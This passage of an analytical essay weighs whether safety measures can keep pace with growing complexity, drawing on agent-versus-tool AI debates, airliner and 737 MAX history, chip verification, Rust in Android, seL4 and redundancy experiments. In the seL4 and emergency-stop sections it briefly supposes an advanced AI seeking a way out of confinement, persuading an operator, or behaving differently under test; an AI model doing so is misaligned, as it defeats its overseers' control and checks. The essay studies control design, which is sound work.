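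An open agency could match this advantage. Running up to 10 tests on a furnace is a bounded task, and a system can choose the temperatures itself without any wider freedom. Drexler does not limit his systems to giving advice, so Branwen's argument about intelligence applies more to pure tools than to open agencies, though his argument about speed applies to both.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler replies that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions. A defence system may have to respond to an attack in milliseconds, but people can decide beforehand which responses they permit, and they can choose among excellent options at a human pace. He also distinguishes systems that act in the world from basic AI research, which people can guide and monitor without approving every step. His argument is convincing where the urgent decisions are small and the important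 ones can wait, but less so in business or war if a rival can change strategy within hours.

*Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) mostly agrees with Drexler. It suggests that intelligence is hard to build, while making an intelligent system act as an agent is more like writing a prompt. If so, researchers can get intelligence without agency. But this also supports Branwen's position, because anyone with access to a powerful service could then easily turn it into an agent. Drexler has acknowledged that language models may make general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that people will probably develop them. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* lists questions he says little about, including when people would want agents anyway.

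His plan for a world with dangerous agents is to have defenders that are at least as capable and have far more resources. He argues that superintelligent security services will exist before such agents, or readily could, because the technology needed to build the agents could build the services first. He expects developers to choose that order, but nothing in the architecture requires them to.

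## The record of aircraft, chips and large software

Engineers have tested Wentworth's objection, that safe parts need not make a safe whole, for as long as they have built large machines. Airliners, computer chips and operating systems have all grown enormously in recent decades, and people have counted their failures. Airliners became safer per flight as their software grew, and some large software came to have fewer faults per line of code. Chip designers kept pace with the growth of their chips for about 20 years and then seem to have fallen behind.

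### Airliners

The Boeing 707, which began carrying passengers in 1958, had no software. The Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, uses about 6.5 million lines of code to run its avionics and onboard support systems, according to Robert Charette's article *This Car Runs on Code* (2009). Military aircraft give an idea of the growth in between. NASA's *Study on Flight Software Complexity* (2009) reports that software performed 8% of the functions of the F-4 fighter in 1960, 45% of the F-16's in 1982 and 80% of the F-22's in 2000.

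Flying became much safer over the same decades. In *Airline Safety* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the chance that a passenger boarding a commercial flight anywhere in the world will die on it.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
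| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, even though the last period includes both crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Software doesn't explain all of the decline, because engines also became more reliable, pilots trained in better simulators, and investigators published the causes of crashes so that other airlines could learn from them. Still, anyone who thinks added complexity must make a system less safe has to explain why these other improvements outweighed the added danger for half a century.

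Some of the added software is a form of control. One program compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground and warns the pilots if they are about to hit a mountain. Another, on most modern Airbus aircraft, normally stops the pilots from stalling the aircraft or banking it too steeply. In Airbus's accident statistics, aircraft with such limits have a lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents than the previous generation. Airbus has an interest in that comparison, and airlines that fly newer aircraft may also have better training and maintenance.

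### Aircraft that only a computer can fly

In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, the pilot's stick sends signals to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. This lets engineers build aircraft that no pilot could fly unaided.

A conventional aircraft is stable, so if a gust lifts its nose, the nose tends to come down again. Designers usually get this stability from a tail that pushes downwards, so the wings have to produce extra lift, which adds drag. An unstable aircraft can avoid some of that drag and turn more quickly, but any deviation grows unless something corrects it. On the X-29, an American research aircraft that first flew in 1984, a deviation could double in about 0.12 seconds, so an uncorrected deviation of one degree would reach about 32 degrees in 0.6 seconds. Its computers issued up to 40 corrections a second.

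Here better control makes a more capable aircraft possible, as good brakes allow a higher speed. But instability also uses up some of the controller's margin for error. The control theorist Gunter Stein explained why in his lecture *Respect the Unstable*, using a theorem about feedback. A controller that suppresses some disturbances must amplify others. If the aircraft's deviations grow at rate p and the controller works over a range of frequencies Ω, the average amplification over that range is

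e^(πp/Ω)

where the average is geometric and the aircraft has one unstable mode. With p = 6 per second and Ω = 40 radians per second, close to Stein's figures for the X-29, this is 1.6. For a stable aircraft it would be 1. An aircraft twice as unstable would have an average of 2.6 with the same controller, but a controller with twice the range would bring it back to 1.6.

Yampolskiy proposed a conjugate pair without a measure for either quantity, whereas this theorem defines measures for both and the rate of exchange between them. It describes a real tradeoff for any given controller, but it also shows how engineers can escape it for a while by building faster sensors and actuators. The theorem assumes that the aircraft responds in proportion to its controls, which stops being true when a control surface reaches its maximum speed. In 1993 an unstable Swedish fighter, the Gripen, crashed during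 a display over Stockholm after the pilot's rapid stick movements had pushed the control surfaces to that limit.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines and mounted them further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, the company added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. On 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, MCAS responded to false readings and repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

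MCAS took its reading of the aircraft's angle to the airflow from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Indonesian investigators found that on the first aircraft to crash, the sensor's readings were wrong by about 21 degrees. The software then did what its designers had specified for a nose that was too high, so testing it against that specification would have revealed no fault.

The mistakes were in the assumptions connecting the parts. Boeing's engineers at first planned for MCAS to move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when a second measurement, of the force on the aircraft, was also high. They later extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the force requirement. They also assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and counter it within about four seconds. But the US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019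 that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other alarms that a false reading would set off. The pilots who crashed had to work out what was happening while dealing with several warnings at once.

Commercial pressure also contributed. In its 2020 report on the MAX, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a contract under which Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to switch to the plane. After the first crash, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

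The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and never pushes so hard that the pilots can't pull the nose up. The aircraft carries as many passengers as before, so there was no technical need to trade its capability for safety, but this became clear only after two crashes and a 20-month grounding in the United States.

### Chips

The average microprocessor had 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, according to Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*, so the number doubled about every two years. NVIDIA says its Rubin AI processor has 336 billion, up from 208 billion in the previous generation, Blackwell.

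A chip achieves *first-silicon success* when its first manufactured version is good enough to go into production. Otherwise, the designers correct the design and pay for another version, called a *respin*. Siemens, which sells software for checking chip designs, surveys the industry with Wilson Research Group every two years. *Part 12* of the 2022 results gives a success rate of about 30% for the previous two decades and 24% for 2022. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, also from Siemens, reports 14.4% for 2024 and 5% for 2026.

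In a simple model of these figures, serious flaws occur at random across chip projects, with an average of m per first version, so the share of projects whose first version has none is e^(−m).

| Survey | First-silicon success | Serious flaws per first version, on this model |
|---|---|---|
| Two decades before 2022 | about 30% | 1.2 |
| 2022 | 24% | 1.4 |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 1.9 |
| 2026 | 5% | 3.0 |

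In 20 years of doubling every two years, transistor counts grow about a thousandfold. A steady success rate over that time means flaws per transistor must have fallen about a thousandfold too. This somewhat overstates the engineers' improvement, because many of the transistors are in memory cells that repeat one small design. Between 2024 and 2026, by contrast, the implied number of flaws per chip rose by 55%, roughly as much as the transistor count grew from Blackwell to Rubin. If other chips grew at a similar rate, designers have stopped reducing flaws per transistor.

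The fall from 30% to 5% is less certain because the survey changed how it found respondents. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that it recruited people from industry lists until 2022 and has used a commercial sample provider since 2024, so the earlier and later results are not directly comparable. The last two surveys used the same method. According to Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study*, 320 people working on the relevant kinds of chip took part in 2026. If all of them answered the question, about 16 reported success. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop from 14.4% to 5%, but a change in the kinds of chips that respondents design might explain some of it, as the 2026 survey included a particularly large number of people who design processors and AI chips.

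Companies had meanwhile put more staff into assurance. Siemens' *Part 8*, also from the 2022 results, reports that demand for verification engineers, who check designs, grew by 6.2% a year from 2007 to 2022, while demand for design engineers grew by 2.7%. Over those 15 years, the number of verification engineers grew about 2.5-fold and the number of designers about 1.5-fold. By 2022 projects had about one of each, although processor projects often had five verification engineers per designer. Designers also spent 49% of their own time on verification, so where the two groups were equal in number, about three quarters of their combined time went into checking.

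This growth in staff is small compared with the growth in transistors, which was about 170-fold in 15 years. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report* likewise says that verification took 53% of project time in 2018, hardly more than in 2012. Engineers limited the extra work partly by reusing blocks that were already verified. Siemens says that projects that spend very little time on verification typically contain many such blocks. So for chips, the strong version of the scaling claim, that checking must grow faster than the system, was false for a long time.

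It is unclear why first-silicon success has fallen. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* suggests that the hardest failures increasingly arise where hardware, software, power management and security meet. A finished product can fail even if every block is correct and every formal check passes. But Siemens warns that the survey does not establish a cause. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives other explanations for the 2024 figure. Some companies went from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring enough people to check them. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, so their schedules allow for a failed first version. An executive at Synopsys, which also sells chip-design software, attributed 70% of respins to design errors caused by changed specifications.

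First-silicon success is also weak evidence of how often chips fail after customers buy them, because a respin is a sign that somebody caught the flaw before the chip was sold. The figures are therefore better evidence of rising cost and delay than of unsafe products. In 2024, 75% of projects were behind schedule, compared with about two thirds in earlier surveys.

### Linux and Android

Linux is an operating system that runs on most servers and, in modified form, on every Android phone. In 2001 Andy Chou and colleagues searched its kernel, the central part of the system, with a program that detects certain common mistakes in code. Some kinds of fault were up to seven times as frequent per line in device drivers, the code that operates hardware such as printers, as in the rest of the kernel. *Faults in Linux: Ten Years Later* (2011), by Nicolas Palix and colleagues, repeated the search on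 versions released between 2003 and 2010. The kernel more than doubled in size over those years, but faults per line fell. Drivers still contained the most faults, though no longer the most per line.

This result contradicts the idea that code must get worse as it grows. But users also care about the total number of faults, because a fault in one driver can crash the whole kernel. A system that doubles in size while its fault density falls by 30% has 40% more faults. The search also covered only mistakes that a program can recognise, and developers had begun to use similar programs to remove them. Faults that come from conflicting assumptions in two parts of the kernel might have followed a different trend.

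Google reduced one class of software faults by changing programming languages. Many security holes are memory errors, such as when a program writes past the end of the space reserved for some data. C and C++ allow these errors. Rust, a newer language that gives programmers similar control over the machine, rejects most code that might contain them before it can run. The halting problem still allows cautious checkers like this, which sometimes block harmless programs. Programmers can relax some checks inside sections marked "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look hardest.

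Google began writing new parts of Android in Rust. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that these vulnerabilities made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2025. Rust changes also needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Google's engineers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

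Vander Stoep writes that security improvements used to reduce performance or delay features. Here the safer language, Rust, saved time, so in this debate's terms its tax was negative. He estimates that Rust code has over 1,000 times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line than Android's C and C++ code. The estimate depends on a single vulnerability, caught by Google before release, in about 5 million lines of Rust. With only one case, the true rate could plausibly be five times higher, or one per million lines. That would still be about a thousandth of the rate Google gives for C and C++, which is 1,000 per million. A bigger weakness is that attackers and researchers have had much longer to search the older code.

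The comparison of working speed was not an experiment either, because engineers chose which parts of Android to write in Rust and may have chosen parts that were easier to write well. Vander Stoep reduced this problem by comparing changes of similar size from overlapping groups of developers. Code review became much faster between 2023 and 2024, which he tentatively attributes to growing experience with Rust. If he is right, a company that measured the effort of using Rust only in the first year would have overestimated the effort needed later.

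### Proofs that made Amazon's software faster

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses mathematical models and proofs to check some of its most important software. Brooker and Desai describe in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* how this also improved performance. The computers that run Aurora, an AWS database, have to exchange messages to agree on a change before it becomes permanent. Engineers modelled this exchange and found a way to cut it from two network round trips to one and a half without weakening any guarantee. Engineers also sped up an encryption routine by as much as 94% and proved that the faster version was still correct.

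Engineers can use a bolder, faster design if they can check it. AWS's authorization engine, which decides a billion times a second whether a customer may use some data, had become so critical that its maintainers hesitated to change it. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* that they spent four years building a replacement and proving that it met its specification, with about five lines of specification and proof for each line of working code. The new engine is three times as fast as the old one. A rewrite without proofs might have been just as fast, but AWS might not have risked deploying it.

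The proofs could not show whether the specification itself was right. Before relying on the new engine, the engineers ran it alongside the old one on real requests and compared the answers. This exposed unusual cases that the specification had missed. It took eight versions for the two engines to agree on 10¹⁵ requests, about 12 days of full traffic.

AWS's *An unexpected discovery* reports that the company's verified code is often faster than the unverified code it replaces. AWS has a reason to publicise its successes, and its engineers choose projects where they expect proof to be worth the effort. These cases show that control and performance can rise together, but not how often they do.

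Brooker and Desai also acknowledge that these methods miss some failures. In a *metastable failure*, a temporary problem leaves a system in a bad state that outlasts it. For example, a service might be able to handle 1,000 requests a second and normally get 800. After a brief fault, every customer's program retries each failed request three times, so the service receives 3,200 attempts a second and fails at nearly all of them. It can't recover until new requests drop below 250 a second, although it handled 800 before the fault. Retrying is sensible for each program, and the failure appears only when thousands of them do it together.

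AWS suffered something similar in October 2025. According to the company, two automated processes that maintained the network address of DynamoDB, another of its databases, interfered with each other and left the address blank. After engineers restored it, a system that manages AWS's servers fell so far behind that its tasks expired before it could finish them, and people had to reduce its workload by hand. AWS teams check DynamoDB's design with formal models, but a model of the database doesn't protect against a fault in the service that publishes its address.

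### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents like this however hard people try to prevent them. He classified systems by two properties. A system has *complex interactions* if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. It has *tight coupling* if one event quickly leads to the next, leaving no time to intervene. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so a problem in one department rarely spreads quickly to the rest. Perrow thought nuclear power stations had both properties, so an occasional serious accident was normal for them.

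His main case was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they reduced its emergency cooling.

Perrow also warned that safety devices add interactions of their own. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that designers had added as a precaution came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. If safeguards cause failures often enough, adding more of them eventually makes a complex system more dangerous.

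Modern airliners have more interactions than older ones and far fewer fatal accidents, but this doesn't refute Perrow's theory that accidents can't be eliminated. He didn't claim that they must become more frequent, and he wanted people to abandon nuclear power but to tolerate air travel and keep improving it. His theory is compatible with both the falling accident rate and the two MAX crashes, which makes it hard to test. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins also complained that Perrow had no clear way to measure complexity or coupling, so a critic can classify a system after seeing whether it failed.

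Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers in California gave a different answer. They studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed the low accident rates to constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let junior staff halt an operation. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. He had expected the record to favour the Californian group's theory, but concluded that Perrow's explained it better.

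The useful part of Perrow's theory for AI may be that engineers can choose how tightly to couple a system. Adding slack usually reduces capacity. A runway can handle 40 landings an hour if aircraft land every 90 seconds, but only 30 if controllers leave 120 seconds between them. A company that makes its AI agents wait before acting on each other's output would face the same tradeoff. The agents would work more slowly, but somebody would have time to stop a mistake from spreading.

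### Leveson's systems argument

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system and that reliable parts do not guarantee it. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that sensors in the lander's legs probably registered a landing when the legs jolted as they unfolded high above the ground. The software then switched off the engines, as it was programmed to do on landing. The jolt was normal for the legs, but nobody had programmed the software to ignore it.

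Leveson treats an accident as a failure of control. Regulators place limits on companies, companies on operators, and operators on machines, and each needs accurate information about the level below. An analyst using her method identifies when each command in a system would be dangerous, including when it comes at the wrong time or not at all. For MCAS, the analyst would start with a command to lower the nose when the nose is not too high, then look for what could lead the software to issue that command. One obvious cause is a single bad sensor.

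Her argument counts against assuring an AI system by testing its parts and multiplying their success rates, but it does not rule out building from bounded parts. Once engineers know about the jolt, they can handle it in one part, by having the software ignore the leg sensors until just before landing. They have to study the whole system to discover that this rule is necessary, but checking afterwards that the software follows it is a small job.

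Leveson's method lists dangers without giving their probabilities, so a regulator can't use it to judge whether a design is safe enough. It also depends on what the analysts can imagine. Boeing considered a false activation of MCAS, but its analysis went wrong because it assumed that pilots would react quickly.

### Survivors, spending and specifications

Aircraft, chips and operating systems that have been in use for decades are a biased sample. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and its operators grounded it in 1954 after several had broken up in flight. Because the early Comets made few flights, they hardly affect long-run accident rates. Users of old software have also already run into many of its faults, and programmers have fixed them. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may not behave like the old one, so much less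 of this experience carries over.

These results also took time and effort. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012 and received approval in 2017, even though it was a new version of an aircraft that had been flying since the 1960s. Airlines, chip companies and regulators increased their checking as their systems grew, so their record doesn't show what happens when a system grows fast and its developers don't check it more. It does suggest that checking can grow much more slowly than the system, as it did for chips, where 2.5 times as many verification engineers handled 170 times as many transistors.

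The most important difference from large language models is that people wrote down what these systems were supposed to do. Developers of the most critical airliner software must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and account for any code that no requirement calls for. AWS could compare its new authorization engine with an old one that already gave the answers customers expected. Training sets a large language model's billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can trace each of them to a requirement. Developers can still specify what the surrounding software must do, such as which files a model may open or how much it may spend. This record applies fairly directly to those outer limits, and much less to the model inside them.

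## Engineering experiments on redundancy, testing and proof

The safety record of airliners depends on money, regulation and practice as well as design, so it can't settle whether connecting good parts properly is enough to make a better system. Some experiments come closer to answering this by varying the number of parts and counting the failures, or by replacing testing with mathematical proof and recording the resources required.

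### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write the same program, and a computer takes a majority vote on the outputs. The arithmetic is the same as for von Neumann's three circuits, so it assumes that the programs fail independently. By the 1980s Airbus was using a two-program variant to control the slats and flaps of the A310.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such failures are independent. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple missile-defence system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million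 inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.5, above the 2.33 threshold for rejecting independence at the 99% level.

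One program from the University of California failed on only 97 inputs. Two programs from the University of Virginia each failed on 94 of those 97, although less than one shared failure would be expected if the programs failed independently. Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

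Programs can also fail together when their programmers' mistakes are unrelated. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 input in 100 is hard, and each program fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Any two fail together on 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent.

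### The dispute, and what voting still gained

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had used a casual classroom process and too little testing. They said that their own study was more rigorous and had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that what mattered was whether programs fail on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults look unrelated. They found no published test of this in their critics' study. NASA later provided better evidence than either side's arguments. Its researchers, including one of the critics, analysed 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics favoured, and they also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

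Voting did reduce failures. In the 1986 experiment, a single program failed on an average of about 700 inputs per million, while a majority vote of three failed on about 40. In NASA's experiment, voting cut the rate from 6,000 per million to 200. But if the 1986 programs had failed independently, a majority vote of three would have failed on only about 1 input per million. An engineer who assumed independence would have expected a system roughly 40 times as reliable as the real one.

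The programs in these experiments were small, and students wrote the ones used in 1986. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers, varying the agent, the model and the programming language. The 48 programs that passed the initial tests failed on an average of 387 inputs per million, less often than the students' programs. Trios of them, deciding by majority vote, failed on an average of 131, about three times as many as the students' trios. Ron and colleagues consider these results strong evidence that voting is useful. However, one bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and any two good ones could outvote it. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures per million inputs, not far above the trios' 131.

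Many of the agents had made the same mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, their programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger than necessary. A flat triangle with a base of 10 and a height of 1 fits inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through its corners has a radius of 13. Changing the programming language or the agent often made no difference. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) likewise found that voting among AI-written programs delivered less than half the gain that independent failures would allow.

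### How long a test would have to run

Testing a whole system until engineers trust it, without examining its parts, takes too long for the most critical systems. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. This is reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

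If a system fails at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is below one in a billion, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system with exactly that rate would have had only a 5% chance of completing it:

e^(−T/10⁹) = 0.05, so T = 10⁹ × ln 20 ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

That is about 342,000 years for one copy of the system, or 342 years for 1,000 copies running in parallel, and a single failure would spoil the result. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for a target ten times as strict. With 10,000 copies on test, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

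Littlewood and Strigini give a rule of thumb for someone with no prior opinion about a program. After t hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running for another t hours without one. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has about a 99% chance of surviving the next 10 hours and a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million.

Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem, because the frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers have to run the system for a long time again before they can trust it.

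Testing redundant versions separately does not solve the problem either, because it does not show how often they fail together. Butler and Finelli suppose that each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about 3 times in 100 million hours. If they actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing has about a 92% chance of revealing no such failure. Engineers who saw none and assumed independence would believe that their system was over 300 times as reliable as it was.

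These limits matter less for a function that people seldom use but can test quickly. Suppose the operators of an AI system want its emergency stop to fail at most once in 10,000 uses. About 30,000 trials in realistic conditions without a failure would give them 95% confidence, and a computer might run those in a day. Testing can therefore provide good evidence about some controls even when it provides little about the rest of the system's behavior. The trials would have to include the situations in which somebody would use the stop, and they would be worthless if the system behaved differently during tests.

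Evidence that a continuously running function will almost never fail has to come from something other than testing. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers cannot use experiments to choose between redundancy and proof at this level of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini thought proof might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no problem that qualified.

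### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel has full control of the computer, so a fault in it can defeat every other protection. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the C code of a small kernel, seL4, does what its specification says for every possible input. The proof rules out crashes and many of the memory errors that attackers exploit.

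The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and its proof about 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 on seL4 itself and the rest on general tools and methods. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving a second kernel of this kind would take 6 person-years. Ordinary use of the C code exposed 16 defects before the proof began in earnest, and the proof exposed another 144.

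The proven kernel was only slightly slower than a similar kernel with hand-tuned code and no proof. Sending a message between programs, the operation that matters most in such a kernel, took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206. But the designers had kept the kernel simple so that they could prove things about it, and the proof covered only a single processor core. The main drawbacks of assurance were therefore the labour it took and the features left out, rather than lost speed.

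The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code and the boot code were correct. Researchers later extended the proof to the compiled program on one type of processor, which removed the need to trust the compiler there. A correct kernel can still leak secrets through how long its operations take, and its specification may omit something users need.

A proved kernel can also confine unverified software. In a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers put seL4 on the mission computer of an unmanned Boeing helicopter and gave hired attackers full control of a Linux system running on top of it. The attackers could crash Linux but could not break out into the rest of the computer. Linux has thousands of times as much code as seL4, but the engineers didn't have to verify any of it. This supports the idea of putting bounded, checkable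 limits around a complicated system. Unlike Linux, though, an advanced AI might itself look for a way out or persuade an operator to open one.

Proofs can also take much more work as systems grow. Daniel Matichuk and colleagues (2015) examined thousands of results from seL4 and other projects and found that the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement it proved. On that pattern, a statement ten times as large needs a proof 100 times as long, while ten separate statements of the original size need only ten times as much proof in total. The scaling claim, that control gets harder faster than the system grows, would then hold for a design that had to be proved as a whole, but not for one that engineers could divide cleanly. In practice, they would also have to prove that the pieces work together.

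### Proofs written by AI

Much of seL4's cost was experts' time, and AI systems can now do some of their work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, and on 27% in Lean, which automates less. On an older set of Dafny tasks that required only the proof, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

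Those programs were short. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) used the seL4 kernel instead. It reports that a fairly small language model proved about 52% of 660 theorems from the kernel's existing proof, compared with 27% in earlier work. Stronger models have appeared since, so both sets of figures probably understate what AI can do now. But the people who verified seL4 had already decided which theorems to prove and in what order, which was a large part of the original job. Some of the proofs were also public, so they may have been in a model's training data.

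Because the checker rejects invalid proofs, even a mistake that several models share only wastes computing time and doesn't make the software less safe, and a model that fails nine times in ten can still be useful. Writing proofs is therefore very likely getting easier, but people still have to decide what the software should do.

### Larger quantum codes with fewer errors

Quantum computers store information in *qubits*, which are so easily disturbed that long calculations are unworkable without error correction. A *surface code* spreads one logical qubit over a grid of physical qubits. Repeated measurements compare neighbouring qubits without reading the stored information, much like tests that show only whether a group contains an odd or even number of errors. Ordinary software then uses the results to work out which errors probably occurred.

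The size of the grid is its *distance*, d. A code of distance d can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors, so increasing the distance by 2 lets it correct one more, but also adds qubits that can go wrong. As with von Neumann's circuits, a larger grid has fewer logical errors only if the physical qubits' error rate is below a threshold. If the rate is above the threshold, enlarging the grid increases logical errors.

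Google's researchers crossed that threshold convincingly in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024). The logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 each time the distance increased by 2. At distance 7, the rate was 0.143% per correction cycle, and the logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit. The other rates in the table follow from the factor of 2.14, and the last row is an extrapolation.

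| Distance | Qubits in the basic grid | Errors it can always correct | Logical errors per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 1 | about 0.65% |
| 5 | 49 | 2 | about 0.31% |
| 7 | 97 | 3 | 0.143% |
| 27 | 1,457 | 13 | about 0.00007% |

Going from distance 7 to distance 27 would increase the number of qubits 15-fold and reduce the error rate about 2,000-fold. Later experiments found the same pattern with smaller gains. In 2025 Google reported a factor of 1.56 for a different kind of code, and a group at the University of Science and Technology of China reported 1.4 for a surface code.

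This experiment is the clearest case of added complexity making a system more reliable, because the researchers changed little except the size of the code and used the same kind of qubit in the larger grids as in the smaller ones. However, the experiment only preserved stored information and did not run a useful program.

Google's researchers also ran into shared errors when they tested a simpler quantum error-correcting code, which protects against only one of the two basic kinds of quantum error, up to distance 29. The error rate stopped improving at about one in 10 billion cycles, because about once an hour something disturbed many qubits together. On an earlier chip the limit had been around one in a million, which the researchers attributed to high-energy radiation. They lowered the limit by changing the chip's design, which adding more qubits would not have done.

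### Conditions for success

In each of these systems, extra parts can remove only the failures that the parts don't share, so redundancy can't bring the failure rate below the rate of shared failures. Chance alone would have produced about 1 failure per million among the 1986 trios, so nearly all of the 40 that remained came from shared difficulties. Google's qubits also had shared failures, but these were rare enough for the grid to keep improving over the sizes tested.

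A precise definition of the right answer was necessary but not sufficient. The missile-defence experiment had one, along with accurate programs and a trustworthy voter. It lacked a check that could catch a mistake shared by most of the programs, because it tested each program only against the output of the others. The quantum code measured its errors directly, and a proof checker applies fixed rules regardless of what the proof's author believed. Testing a finished system also provides an outside check, but it ignores the system's internal structure, so confidence grows only with more hours of testing. The seL4 proof used the structure of the code to cover every input at once, which was possible because the kernel was small and designed to be proved.

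## Experiments on what safety training costs language models

Nobody can write down exactly what a large language model should do, as the designers of seL4 could for their kernel, so developers mostly make models safer by training them further on examples and feedback. Since 2021 researchers have measured how this training affects a model's other abilities. The results range from a model that lost half its score on hard reasoning tests to one that gained several points.

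### Choosing a comparison

*SAVeR²* (2026) proposes a way to train safer *reasoning models*, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. It defines the *safety tax* in the usual way, as the drop in a model's reasoning score between the start and the end of safety training.

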